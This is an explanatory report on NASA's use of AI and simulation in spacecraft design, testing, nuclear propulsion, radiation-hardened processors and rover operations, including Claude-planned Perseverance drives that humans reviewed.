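The fourth step matters even when a surrogate has a small average error, because a search for the best score also favours errors that make a design look better than it is. Suppose 1,000 designs all weigh 15 tonnes, and the surrogate's estimates have random errors with a standard deviation of 100 kilograms. The design that looks lightest will, on average, appear about 320 kilograms lighter than it is. This error tends to grow as the team searches more designs.

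### NASA's AI-designed brackets

NASA has already used software to design real parts. *Generative Design and Digital Manufacturing* (McClelland, 2022) describes a bracket for EXCITE, a balloon-borne telescope for studying planets around other stars. The bracket had to hold a 1.35-kilogram mirror assembly, survive the jolt of a parachute opening, stay out of the light's path and weigh about 200 grams.

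Two engineers spent two days on the problem. Their first design was too heavy, and their fourth met the requirements but was not practical to manufacture. An engineer using the design software spent about 30 minutes entering the requirements, and the software then ran for about an hour. Its design for milling was about three times as stiff for its weight as the engineers' third attempt, and its design for 3D printing was nearly four times as stiff.

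The tests mostly supported the predictions. The frequency at which each bracket first vibrated strongly was within 3% of the calculated value. Strength was harder to predict. The brackets were safe, generally carrying more than three times the load at which the analysis predicted they would fail, but the analysis wrongly predicted that the printed brackets would be stronger than the milled one. McClelland suggests that the data on the printed metals were less accurate.

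This is good evidence that the software can design small metal parts quickly, but weaker evidence that the Genesis challenge can be met. McClelland developed the process he was assessing, and the largest part made with it by then was 60 centimetres across. The method also differs from the AI in most of this year's headlines. It repeatedly calculates the stresses in a block of material and removes material that carries little load, a type of technique engineers used long before large language models.

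The software speeds up design by iterating quickly. McClelland said it does about one iteration a minute, while people might manage one every week or two, according to Dezeen's *NASA uses AI to design hardware that is "three times better in performance"*. In slides from the following year, NASA (2023) reported going from known requirements to finished parts in under two weeks. By March 2024, the agency planned to use such parts on Dragonfly, a mission to Saturn's moon Titan, and on Mars Sample Return (NASA, 2024). Congress has since declined to fund the existing Mars Sample Return programme.

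McClelland's newer project, Text-to-Spaceship, is closer to what the challenge describes. Reim's *NASA Tests AI's Ability To Engineer A Spaceship* reports that a small NASA group is testing whether teams of AI agents can develop a spacecraft from a couple of sentences. NASA's *AI/ML STIG Seminar* (2026), the announcement of a talk McClelland gave in June, says the work has moved from balloon brackets to full payload designs. The goal is to make mission development ten times faster. Design is an early stage of a mission, though, so showing that the goal has been met will require hardware that has passed its tests.

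### Simulating a landing on Mars

NASA's work on Mars landings shows what a DOE supercomputer can add. A lander carrying astronauts would be too heavy for parachutes to slow in the thin Martian air, so it would have to fire its engines while still flying faster than sound. The exhaust changes the airflow around the lander, which can push it off course. Engineers cannot fully reproduce these conditions in a wind tunnel.

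A team led by NASA's Langley Research Center studied the problem on DOE's Summit supercomputer and then on Frontier. In the most advanced simulation, a lander descended from about 8 kilometres to 1 kilometre in 35 seconds, slowing from roughly 1,900 to 700 kilometres an hour. Flight-control software adjusted the engines as the simulated airflow changed. Earlier runs had used fixed engine settings, so they could not show whether the lander would stay under control.

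This was a conventional physics simulation, not AI. The team could train an AI surrogate on the results to help engineers test the thousands of combinations of wind, speed and engine faults they need to try. But nobody has landed a vehicle of this size on Mars, so engineers can't check the simulation or the surrogate against a real landing.

### Why testing limits the gain

In NASA's 2023 slides, the software shortens the work between requirements and manufacturing, but inspection and qualification still follow. Suppose a part takes three months to design, one to make and eight to test and approve. Designing it ten times faster would cut the total from 12 months to 9.3, and the total would still be nine months if design took no time at all.

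Testing takes so long partly because it is hard to prove that failures are rare. Suppose a valve fails once in every 1,000 uses. The chance that it passes n tests in a row is 0.999^n. To be 95% confident that the real failure rate is lower than this, engineers need enough tests to bring that chance down to 5%:

0.999^n = 0.05

n = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(0.999) = about 2,995

They therefore need about 3,000 tests without a failure. One failure raises the number to about 4,700. Even a valve twice as reliable as required, failing once in 2,000 uses, has only a 22% chance of passing all 3,000.

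A failure rate of 1 in 1,000 is not especially strict. If each of a system's 1,000 parts independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing during a mission, the chance that at least one fails is 63%. Engineers add backups for this reason, but they have to test the backups too.

It may be possible to test a valve that opens in a second 3,000 times. If each test lasted 120 hours, to match the lunar darkness, 3,000 tests would take 41 years in a single test chamber. Whole landers are even harder to test enough times. If NASA used the same type of lander for all 21 landings in phase 1 and none failed, it could say with 95% confidence only that the failure rate was below about 13%. After 73 successful landings, the total for all three phases, that upper limit would still be about 4%.

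NASA rarely tries to prove reliability by repeated testing alone. It generally designs metal structures to survive 1.4 times the largest load it expects, and tests them beyond that expected load. Engineers understand metal well enough to learn a lot from a few such tests. This approach works less well for software, which has no equivalent of a load 40% above the expected maximum, or for a new material whose strength varies between batches.

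A better design can take longer to approve. NASA's 3D-printed bracket was stiffer for its weight than the milled one, but the agency's standard for 3D-printed parts, NASA-STD-6030, requires additional tests and inspections. McClelland lists these among the reasons to prefer milling, a mature process with better-known materials.

AI could still save time at this stage. A program could pick the tests most likely to expose a weakness, or spot a small change in vibration that a person would miss. Better designs may also fail fewer tests. In the 12-month example, avoiding one repeat of the eight-month test campaign would save far more time than designing the part ten times faster. But more simulations cannot replace the 3,000 valve tests, because a simulation that leaves out lunar dust will not show the dust's effects, however many times it is run.

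### What NASA's standards require

NASA wrote its standard for models and simulations, NASA-STD-7009, after the loss of the space shuttle Columbia in 2003. During that flight, engineers used a program called Crater to estimate the damage from a piece of foam that hit the wing. The foam was about 640 times the volume of the pieces in Crater's test data. Crater predicted damage deeper than the thickness of the shuttle's protective tiles, but the engineers discounted this because the program usually overestimated damage. The fatal hole was in the leading edge of the wing.

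A surrogate model can fail in the same way outside the range of its training data. The standard requires developers to document a model's assumptions and the range in which it is valid, check that the program solves its equations correctly, compare its results with reality and estimate the uncertainty. If someone uses the model outside its valid range, the report to decision-makers must include an explicit warning. The checks become more demanding as the consequences of a wrong answer grow.

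The easiest way to meet this standard when designing with AI is to keep AI out of the final evidence. In the bracket project, the software proposed a shape, and engineers checked it with standard analysis and physical tests. They didn't have to trust the software, because a bad shape would have failed those checks. An AI agent could propose a whole habitat, and engineers would check it in the same way.

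If NASA wanted to use a surrogate's own predictions as evidence, engineers would need to test the surrogate against simulations left out of its training data, and test the simulation against physical measurements. They should also check the surrogate's stated uncertainty. If its temperature ranges are meant to be right 95% of the time, about 190 of 200 new simulations should fall within their predicted ranges. The surrogate should also return no prediction, or at least give a warning, when a design is unlike anything in its training data.

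The 2022 version of NASA's separate rules for software, NPR 7150.2D, requires projects to apply the same checks to automatically generated code as to code that people write. For safety-critical programs, testers must show that each condition in a decision can change the result. For example, if a valve opens only when the pressure is high and the crew has given permission, testers would have to show that removing either condition keeps it shut.

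An AI agent could write both the valve program and its tests, but it might misunderstand the requirement the same way in both. An independent team should therefore write at least some of the tests from the original requirement.

The rule is much less useful for a neural network that controls the valve directly. A network's code is mostly multiplications and additions, with few explicit decisions, so a handful of tests could cover all of it, even though the network's behaviour depends on weights that may number in the millions. To approve it, NASA would need other measures, such as tests across the full range of sensor readings and a simple backup program that shuts the valve when the pressure is too low.

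## Propulsion, space processors and flight operations

In the space superiority challenge, the Department of Energy also names three narrower uses for AI: more efficient propulsion, processors for extreme environments, and faster analysis of "mission-critical flight information". NASA has projects in all three areas, but they began outside the Genesis Mission.

### Why Isaacman wants more than chemical rockets

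Isaacman included moving beyond chemical rockets in NASA's Genesis strategy at the July summit, FedScoop reported. He names fission and fusion as alternatives in Nuclear News' *NASA and Radiant selected to receive HALEU* (2026). Fission, which splits uranium atoms, already runs power stations and is used in NASA's current reactor projects. Fusion, which joins light atoms, is much less developed.

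A rocket moves forward by throwing material backwards, and the faster it throws the material, the less it has to carry. Chemical rockets are limited because burning fuel can push exhaust out at only about 4.5 kilometres per second. Uranium holds millions of times more energy per kilogram than rocket fuel, so a reactor can drive the exhaust much faster.

Engineers work out the saving with the rocket equation:

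change in velocity = specific impulse × g × ln(starting mass ÷ final mass)

Specific impulse, in seconds, measures how much push an engine gets from each kilogram of propellant. Multiplying it by g (9.81 metres per second squared) gives the exhaust speed, and ln is the natural logarithm. The equation can also give the share of the starting mass that has to be propellant:

propellant share = 1 − e^(−change in velocity ÷ exhaust speed)

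Suppose a spacecraft has to change its velocity by 6 kilometres per second. The table uses typical values for three kinds of engine.

| Engine | Specific impulse | Exhaust speed | Propellant share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical (hydrogen and oxygen) | 450 seconds | 4.4 km/s | 74% |
| Nuclear thermal | 900 seconds | 8.8 km/s | 49% |
| Electric | 3,000 seconds | 29.4 km/s | 18% |

A 100-tonne spacecraft would finish with a mass of 26 tonnes using the chemical engine and 82 tonnes using the electric one. But the 82 tonnes would have to include a reactor, its shield and its radiators, whose mass could offset much of the propellant saved.

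Electric engines also produce very little thrust. If a 12-kilowatt thruster with a specific impulse of 3,000 seconds turned 60% of its power into kinetic energy in its exhaust, it would push with about half a newton, roughly the weight of an egg. With that thrust, a 12-tonne spacecraft would gain 3.5 metres per second each day and need more than nine months to gain one kilometre per second.

Low-thrust flights need a larger total change in velocity. A chemical rocket can escape from low orbit with about 3.2 kilometres per second because it fires for only a few minutes, close to the Earth, where each gain in speed adds the most energy. A low-thrust engine has to spiral outwards for months and needs more than twice as much. If the whole journey took 10 kilometres per second instead of 6, the electric spacecraft's propellant share would rise from 18% to 29%, still far below the chemical rocket's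 74%.

### Two ways to use a reactor

In nuclear electric propulsion, a reactor's heat drives a generator, and the electricity ionises a gas and accelerates it out of the thruster. Sebastian Corbisiero, who directs DOE's technical work on space reactors, called the approach "very low thrust, but very efficient" in an MIT Technology Review article that *Media Monitor* (2026) summarises.

A nuclear thermal engine pumps hydrogen through a hot reactor and out of a nozzle, without a generator. It gives much more thrust than an electric engine but uses more propellant. It could suit crewed missions, because a faster trip exposes astronauts to less radiation. Ground testing is difficult because engineers have to capture the exhaust, which may carry radioactive material from the reactor.

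NASA and the Defense Department tried to build a demonstration nuclear thermal rocket called DRACO, which they hoped to launch as soon as 2027. They ended the project in 2025 because of high costs and the difficulty of testing it safely, according to *Media Monitor*. An official at DARPA, the Defense Department's research agency, said the risks and challenges of launching a reactor "were probably underestimated" at the start, *The Space Review* reported.

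In an April memorandum, the White House (2026) gave priority to nuclear electric propulsion. It told NASA to spend any funding for nuclear thermal propulsion mainly on parts that both kinds of engine can use, such as shielding and reactor controls. Nuclear thermal engines remain an option for later crewed flights to Mars.

### NASA's nuclear flight to Mars

NASA plans to launch Space Reactor-1 (SR-1) Freedom in late 2028. It would be the first spacecraft to take a fission reactor beyond Earth orbit. The Soviet Union put dozens of reactors into orbit, but the United States has flown only one, in 1965.

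NASA's *Space Reactor-1 Freedom* gives the mass of the SR-1 spacecraft as about 12,000 kilograms and its reactor's electrical output as 20 kilowatts. The spacecraft's main body comes from Gateway, NASA's paused project for a space station around the Moon. SR-1 will also carry SkyFall, a capsule with three helicopters that will look for underground ice and scout landing sites on Mars.

DOE's Idaho National Laboratory is designing the mission's reactor, and in the week of the Genesis summit DOE conditionally committed to supply the fuel, uranium enriched to between 5% and 20%. The White House memorandum also makes DOE responsible for nuclear safety and security analysis. On 8 October NASA and DOE signed a broader agreement on space nuclear technology, which took effect on 1 November, according to World Nuclear News' *NASA, DOE join forces for 'new era' of space technologies* (2026). World Nuclear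 News does not connect the agreement with Genesis.

In October, engineers from NASA, DOE and industry settled several parts of SR-1 Freedom's design. Jspace News' *SR-1 Freedom review settles a shorter reactor boom* (2026) reports that they shortened the boom between the reactor and the rest of the spacecraft, which saves mass and makes assembly easier. They have not yet decided how long the reactor will run, how much power it will supply or how many radiator panels it needs.

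The flight plan has also changed. World Nuclear News wrote in October that the reactor would power the thrusters on the way to Mars. By late November, according to Jspace News, the plan was to run the reactor for a first test after leaving Earth orbit, shut it down, and use solar arrays for the cruise. The reactor would restart after SR-1 released SkyFall.

This makes SR-1 more a test of the reactor than a nuclear-powered journey. That is sensible for a first flight, because NASA would be less likely to lose the helicopters if the reactor failed. The main body's solar panels generate 48 kilowatts, more than twice the reactor's output. If that figure applies at the Earth's distance from the Sun, the panels would generate about 21 kilowatts at Mars and less than 2 at Jupiter. A 20-kilowatt reactor would therefore be most useful beyond Mars.

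The schedule is tight. In Payload's *NASA Puts $2B Price Tag on Nuclear Mars Mission*, a member of a National Academies board said that two years of development is more typical of a cubesat, a satellite that can be as small as a shoebox. Lori Glaze, a senior NASA official, agreed that the schedule was ambitious.

NASA has proposed spending about $2.1 billion on SR-1 over four years, excluding SkyFall. That is around 20 times Isaacman's estimate for NASA's entire Genesis contribution. The money would come from NASA's 2027 budget and from funds Congress provided for Gateway in 2025. Isaacman made propulsion part of his Genesis strategy, but the main propulsion project has its own budget and began four months before NASA joined Genesis.

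### The lunar reactor

NASA is also looking for companies to build Lunar Reactor-1, which *NASA Seeks Partners to Design First Nuclear Reactor for the Moon* (Lam, 2026) describes as the first reactor designed to provide electricity on the Moon. NASA published the request on 23 November, and proposals are due by 21 December. The reactor should be ready to launch by 2030, produce 20 kilowatts and run for at least five years, according to *NASA seeks industry partners for a Moon nuclear reactor* (Jspace News, 2026). It must meet DOE's safety standards.

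A reactor could save a lot of weight at the Moon base. Supplying 20 kilowatts would take 16 tonnes of batteries like those in the habitat example for 120 hours of darkness, and about 45 tonnes for a full two-week lunar night.

NASA wants to fly SR-1 first so that it can learn to operate a reactor in space without also having to land one. The two projects should also share suppliers and trained staff. But NASA has only about a year between SR-1's planned launch and 2030, so if SR-1 misses its 2028 launch window, NASA may have to finish the lunar reactor without those lessons.

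### Where AI could help with reactors

Radiators show why a space reactor is a good problem for AI-assisted design. In this simplified example, the generator turns a quarter of the reactor's heat into electricity. To produce 20 kilowatts it needs 80 kilowatts of heat, and the radiators have to get rid of the other 60. In space they can do this only by glowing in the infrared:

radiating area = waste heat ÷ (emissivity × σ × temperature⁴)

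Emissivity measures how well a surface radiates, and σ is a constant, 5.67 × 10^-8. With an emissivity of 0.9 and a temperature of 450 kelvin (177°C), the area is about 29 square metres. At 500 kelvin it would be 19 if nothing else changed.

But a hotter radiator makes the generator less efficient. If its efficiency fell to 22%, the reactor would have to supply 91 kilowatts of heat, and the radiating area would be 22 square metres. The radiator would be about 7 square metres smaller, but the reactor would have to be more powerful, which may require a heavier shield.

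The boom's length also affects how much shielding is needed. Radiation weakens with the square of the distance, so halving the distance to the electronics roughly quadruples their dose unless engineers improve the shielding. Engineers calculate the dose by simulating the paths of huge numbers of particles, which is slow. A surrogate model could quickly estimate the dose for thousands of combinations of boom, shield and radiator.

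The closest link to Genesis is Idaho National Laboratory, which is designing SR-1's reactor and also leads Prometheus, a project to speed up reactor design. If the laboratory used Prometheus's tools on a space reactor, Genesis would directly help a NASA mission. SR-1 is probably too far along to benefit much, but the White House also wants a reactor of at least 100 kilowatts ready to launch in the 2030s, and more of its design remains to be done.

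NASA would still need ground tests if it used AI. The White House memorandum requires tests of hardware performance but leaves a test of the full system optional. If NASA skipped that test, the full system would run for the first time in space. Engineers would then rely more on simulations and have less data to check them against.

### What radiation does to a computer

Radiation is a problem for any spacecraft's electronics, including those far from a reactor. movetheneedle.news' *Indiana University and imec to test chips for space radiation* (2026) describes three main kinds of damage:

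- A single particle can change a stored bit from 0 to 1 or back. The chip still works, but with a wrong number in its memory.
- Charge builds up in the chip's insulating layers over months or years and changes its electrical behaviour.
- Particles knock atoms out of place in the semiconductor, which leaves permanent defects.

One wrong bit can cause a large error. In binary, the number 5 is 00000101. If a particle flips the first bit, it becomes 10000101, or 133. A program that should open a valve for 5 seconds might then hold it open for more than two minutes.

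The effect of a flipped bit on an AI model depends on which bit it is. In the usual 32-bit format, flipping the last bit of a weight of 0.5 changes the weight by less than a ten-millionth. Flipping the highest bit of its exponent changes the weight to about 1.7 × 10^38, which would probably ruin the model's output.

A common defence is to do each calculation three times and take the majority answer. If each copy has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of being wrong, the chance that at least two are wrong is:

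3 × 0.001² × 0.999 + 0.001³ = about 3 in a million

This takes about three times as many circuits and more power. Engineers also add spare bits that let the computer detect and correct errors in memory. If an error still gets through, the spacecraft may enter safe mode, in which it shuts down all non-essential systems and waits for operators to fix the problem.

These protections help explain why flight computers lag behind those on the ground. Chipmakers also sell few space processors, and each new design takes years to develop and test, so missions tend to reuse one that has already flown. Glitchwire's *NASA's HPSC Processor Tests 500x Faster Than Current Spaceflight Computers* cites the RAD750, a 200-megahertz chip from 2001 that runs both the Perseverance rover and the James Webb Space Telescope.

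### NASA's new flight processor

NASA's planned replacement is the High Performance Spaceflight Computing processor, a complete computer on a chip that fits in the palm of a hand. In 2022, NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) chose the company Microchip to build it, and Microchip paid for its own research and development.

JPL began testing the chip in February 2026 by exposing it to radiation, heat, cold and shock. Engineers also ran landing scenarios from real missions on it, which require processing large amounts of sensor data quickly. The design goal was up to 100 times the capacity of current flight computers, and JPL's *Hello Universe* (2026) reports early indications that the chip reaches 500 times.

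JPL does not specify which program produced the higher figure or how much power the chip was using. The choice of program matters because a chip with many processing cores speeds up some jobs far more than others. Image analysis splits easily into parts that run at the same time, while a control program often has to finish one step before starting the next. At 500 times the speed, a ten-minute image analysis would take 1.2 seconds, but other programs on the spacecraft might not gain as much.

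In August, the chip still had to pass qualification, according to Space Daily's *A NASA processor now being tested at JPL* (2026). By late October, Microchip's product page rated it for a total radiation dose of 100 krad and listed tests up to 200 krad, according to EconoTimes' *Microchip Reports 200-krad TID Result for Spaceflight Processor* (2026). These figures cover slow damage from accumulated dose, not how often single particles cause errors, which is measured separately. NASA needs a better chip, since its fiscal 2026 report ranks onboard computing third among 32 technology shortfalls.

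The processor is not part of Genesis. The programme does include AXESS, a DOE project to design chips for radiation and extreme cold, but DOE has not linked it to NASA. AI could help such a project decide which circuits need protection. For a chip with a million storage cells, simulating a flipped bit in each cell at 1,000 different moments would take a billion runs. At a minute each, these would occupy 10,000 processors for about ten weeks. A surrogate model trained on a small sample of the runs could help identify the cells where a flipped bit would be most dangerous, and engineers could protect those instead of building everything in triplicate. They would still need to test the finished chip in a particle beam.

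### Perseverance's AI-planned drives

The third use, faster analysis of flight information, is the vaguest and could cover anything from planning a rover's route to predicting a pump failure. The best-known recent example was on Mars in December 2025, seven months before NASA joined Genesis.

On 8 and 10 December, Perseverance drove 210 and 246 metres in Jezero Crater along routes planned with Anthropic's model Claude. According to JPL's *NASA's Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars*, Claude used the same images and data as human planners, including orbital images and slope measurements. It then produced waypoints, the places where the rover takes up new instructions. Human planners usually put waypoints no more than 100 metres apart, R&D World reports.

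NASA's statement that the AI created the route "without the input of human route planners" applies only to the first draft, which engineers reviewed and changed slightly. Before sending the commands, they also ran the plan through a digital twin of the rover and checked more than 500,000 telemetry variables (the readings a spacecraft sends to Earth), according to Particle.news' *NASA Confirms Perseverance's First AI-Planned Drives on Mars*.

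Claude ran on computers on Earth, so the rover needed no new hardware. Running a large AI model on the ground is the easiest way to bring it into flight operations, because people have time to find its mistakes. Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* emphasises that an AI wrote the commands, but the checks afterwards were at least as important for safety.

The drives are good evidence that a general-purpose model can plan a usable route, but two drives are too few to show much about how often it would plan a bad one. If one plan in 100 were dangerous, two drives would still both go well 98% of the time. JPL could learn much more by having the model plan hundreds of past drives and comparing its routes with the ones people chose, including in places where the rover ran into trouble.

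### Software that runs on the spacecraft

Perseverance also has its own navigation software, which maps the ground ahead with the rover's cameras and steers around rocks. It evaluated 88% of the distance the rover drove in its first Martian year. It is a conventional program written for this job, and engineers can test it far more thoroughly than a large language model.

NASA has been trying more ambitious onboard software since the 1990s. In May 1999 a program called Remote Agent took control of the Deep Space 1 probe, made its own plans and responded to simulated faults. During the first run, a timing bug that had not shown up in testing left two parts of the program waiting for each other. Controllers noticed when the program failed to switch off the engine on schedule, and ended the run. The probe was safe because the engine was weak and controllers could step in. Remote Agent met its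 remaining goals in a second, shorter run.

Detecting faults is a less ambitious task, and AI may be ready for it sooner. In 2018 Kyle Hundman and colleagues at JPL trained neural networks to predict readings from a satellite and the Curiosity rover, and to raise an alarm when the actual readings differed too much. The system found 84 of 105 known anomalies and raised 12 false alarms. The test data came from around the time of known anomalies, so continuous monitoring of all readings would probably produce many more false alarms for each real fault.

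A program like this can help operators without controlling anything. On Earth, it could search thousands of data channels for early signs of trouble. On a spacecraft with a faster processor, it could also choose which readings to send to Earth first. DOE's supercomputers could help train it on simulated faults, but they can't run it during a landing because the data would take too long to reach them.

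### When the model is wrong and Earth is far away

A radio signal takes about 4 to 24 minutes to travel between Earth and Mars, according to R&D World. If a rover sent a warning, a reply could take up to 48 minutes to arrive, even if controllers answered immediately. A rover moving at 120 metres an hour would drive almost 100 metres in that time. In practice the reply could take much longer, because controllers are not in constant contact with the rover.

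A rover should therefore stop by itself when something looks wrong. If its wheels turn far enough to cover one metre but its cameras show that it has moved only 20 centimetres, it has slipped by 80%. A simple program can then halt the drive without identifying the cause. The rover loses time by stopping, but it is usually safe while parked.

This helps most with mistakes that neither people nor AI can see in advance. In 2009 the Spirit rover got stuck in soft soil, and NASA eventually gave up trying to free it. A model that plans from pictures could also direct a rover into soft soil, because soft ground can look firm. The digital twin might miss the danger too if its description of the soil is wrong. Checking half a million variables shows that the commands suit the rover, but not that the ground will hold it.

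A spacecraft cannot always stop and wait for instructions. Perseverance took about seven minutes to descend from the top of the Martian atmosphere to the ground, but its signals took about 11 minutes to reach Earth, so the rover had already landed when controllers learned that the descent had started. An AI model used in such a descent would need a simpler backup program that could take over immediately, and engineers would have to test the switch between them as carefully as the model itself.

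SR-1's reactor will have to protect itself in the same way. An AI model might help predict the reactor's behaviour, but a separate system should shut the reactor down if it gets too hot, whatever the model recommends. DOE's working group on agents proposes a kill switch for AI that controls physical systems. At Mars, the switch would have to be on the spacecraft, because a command from Earth could take 24 minutes to arrive.
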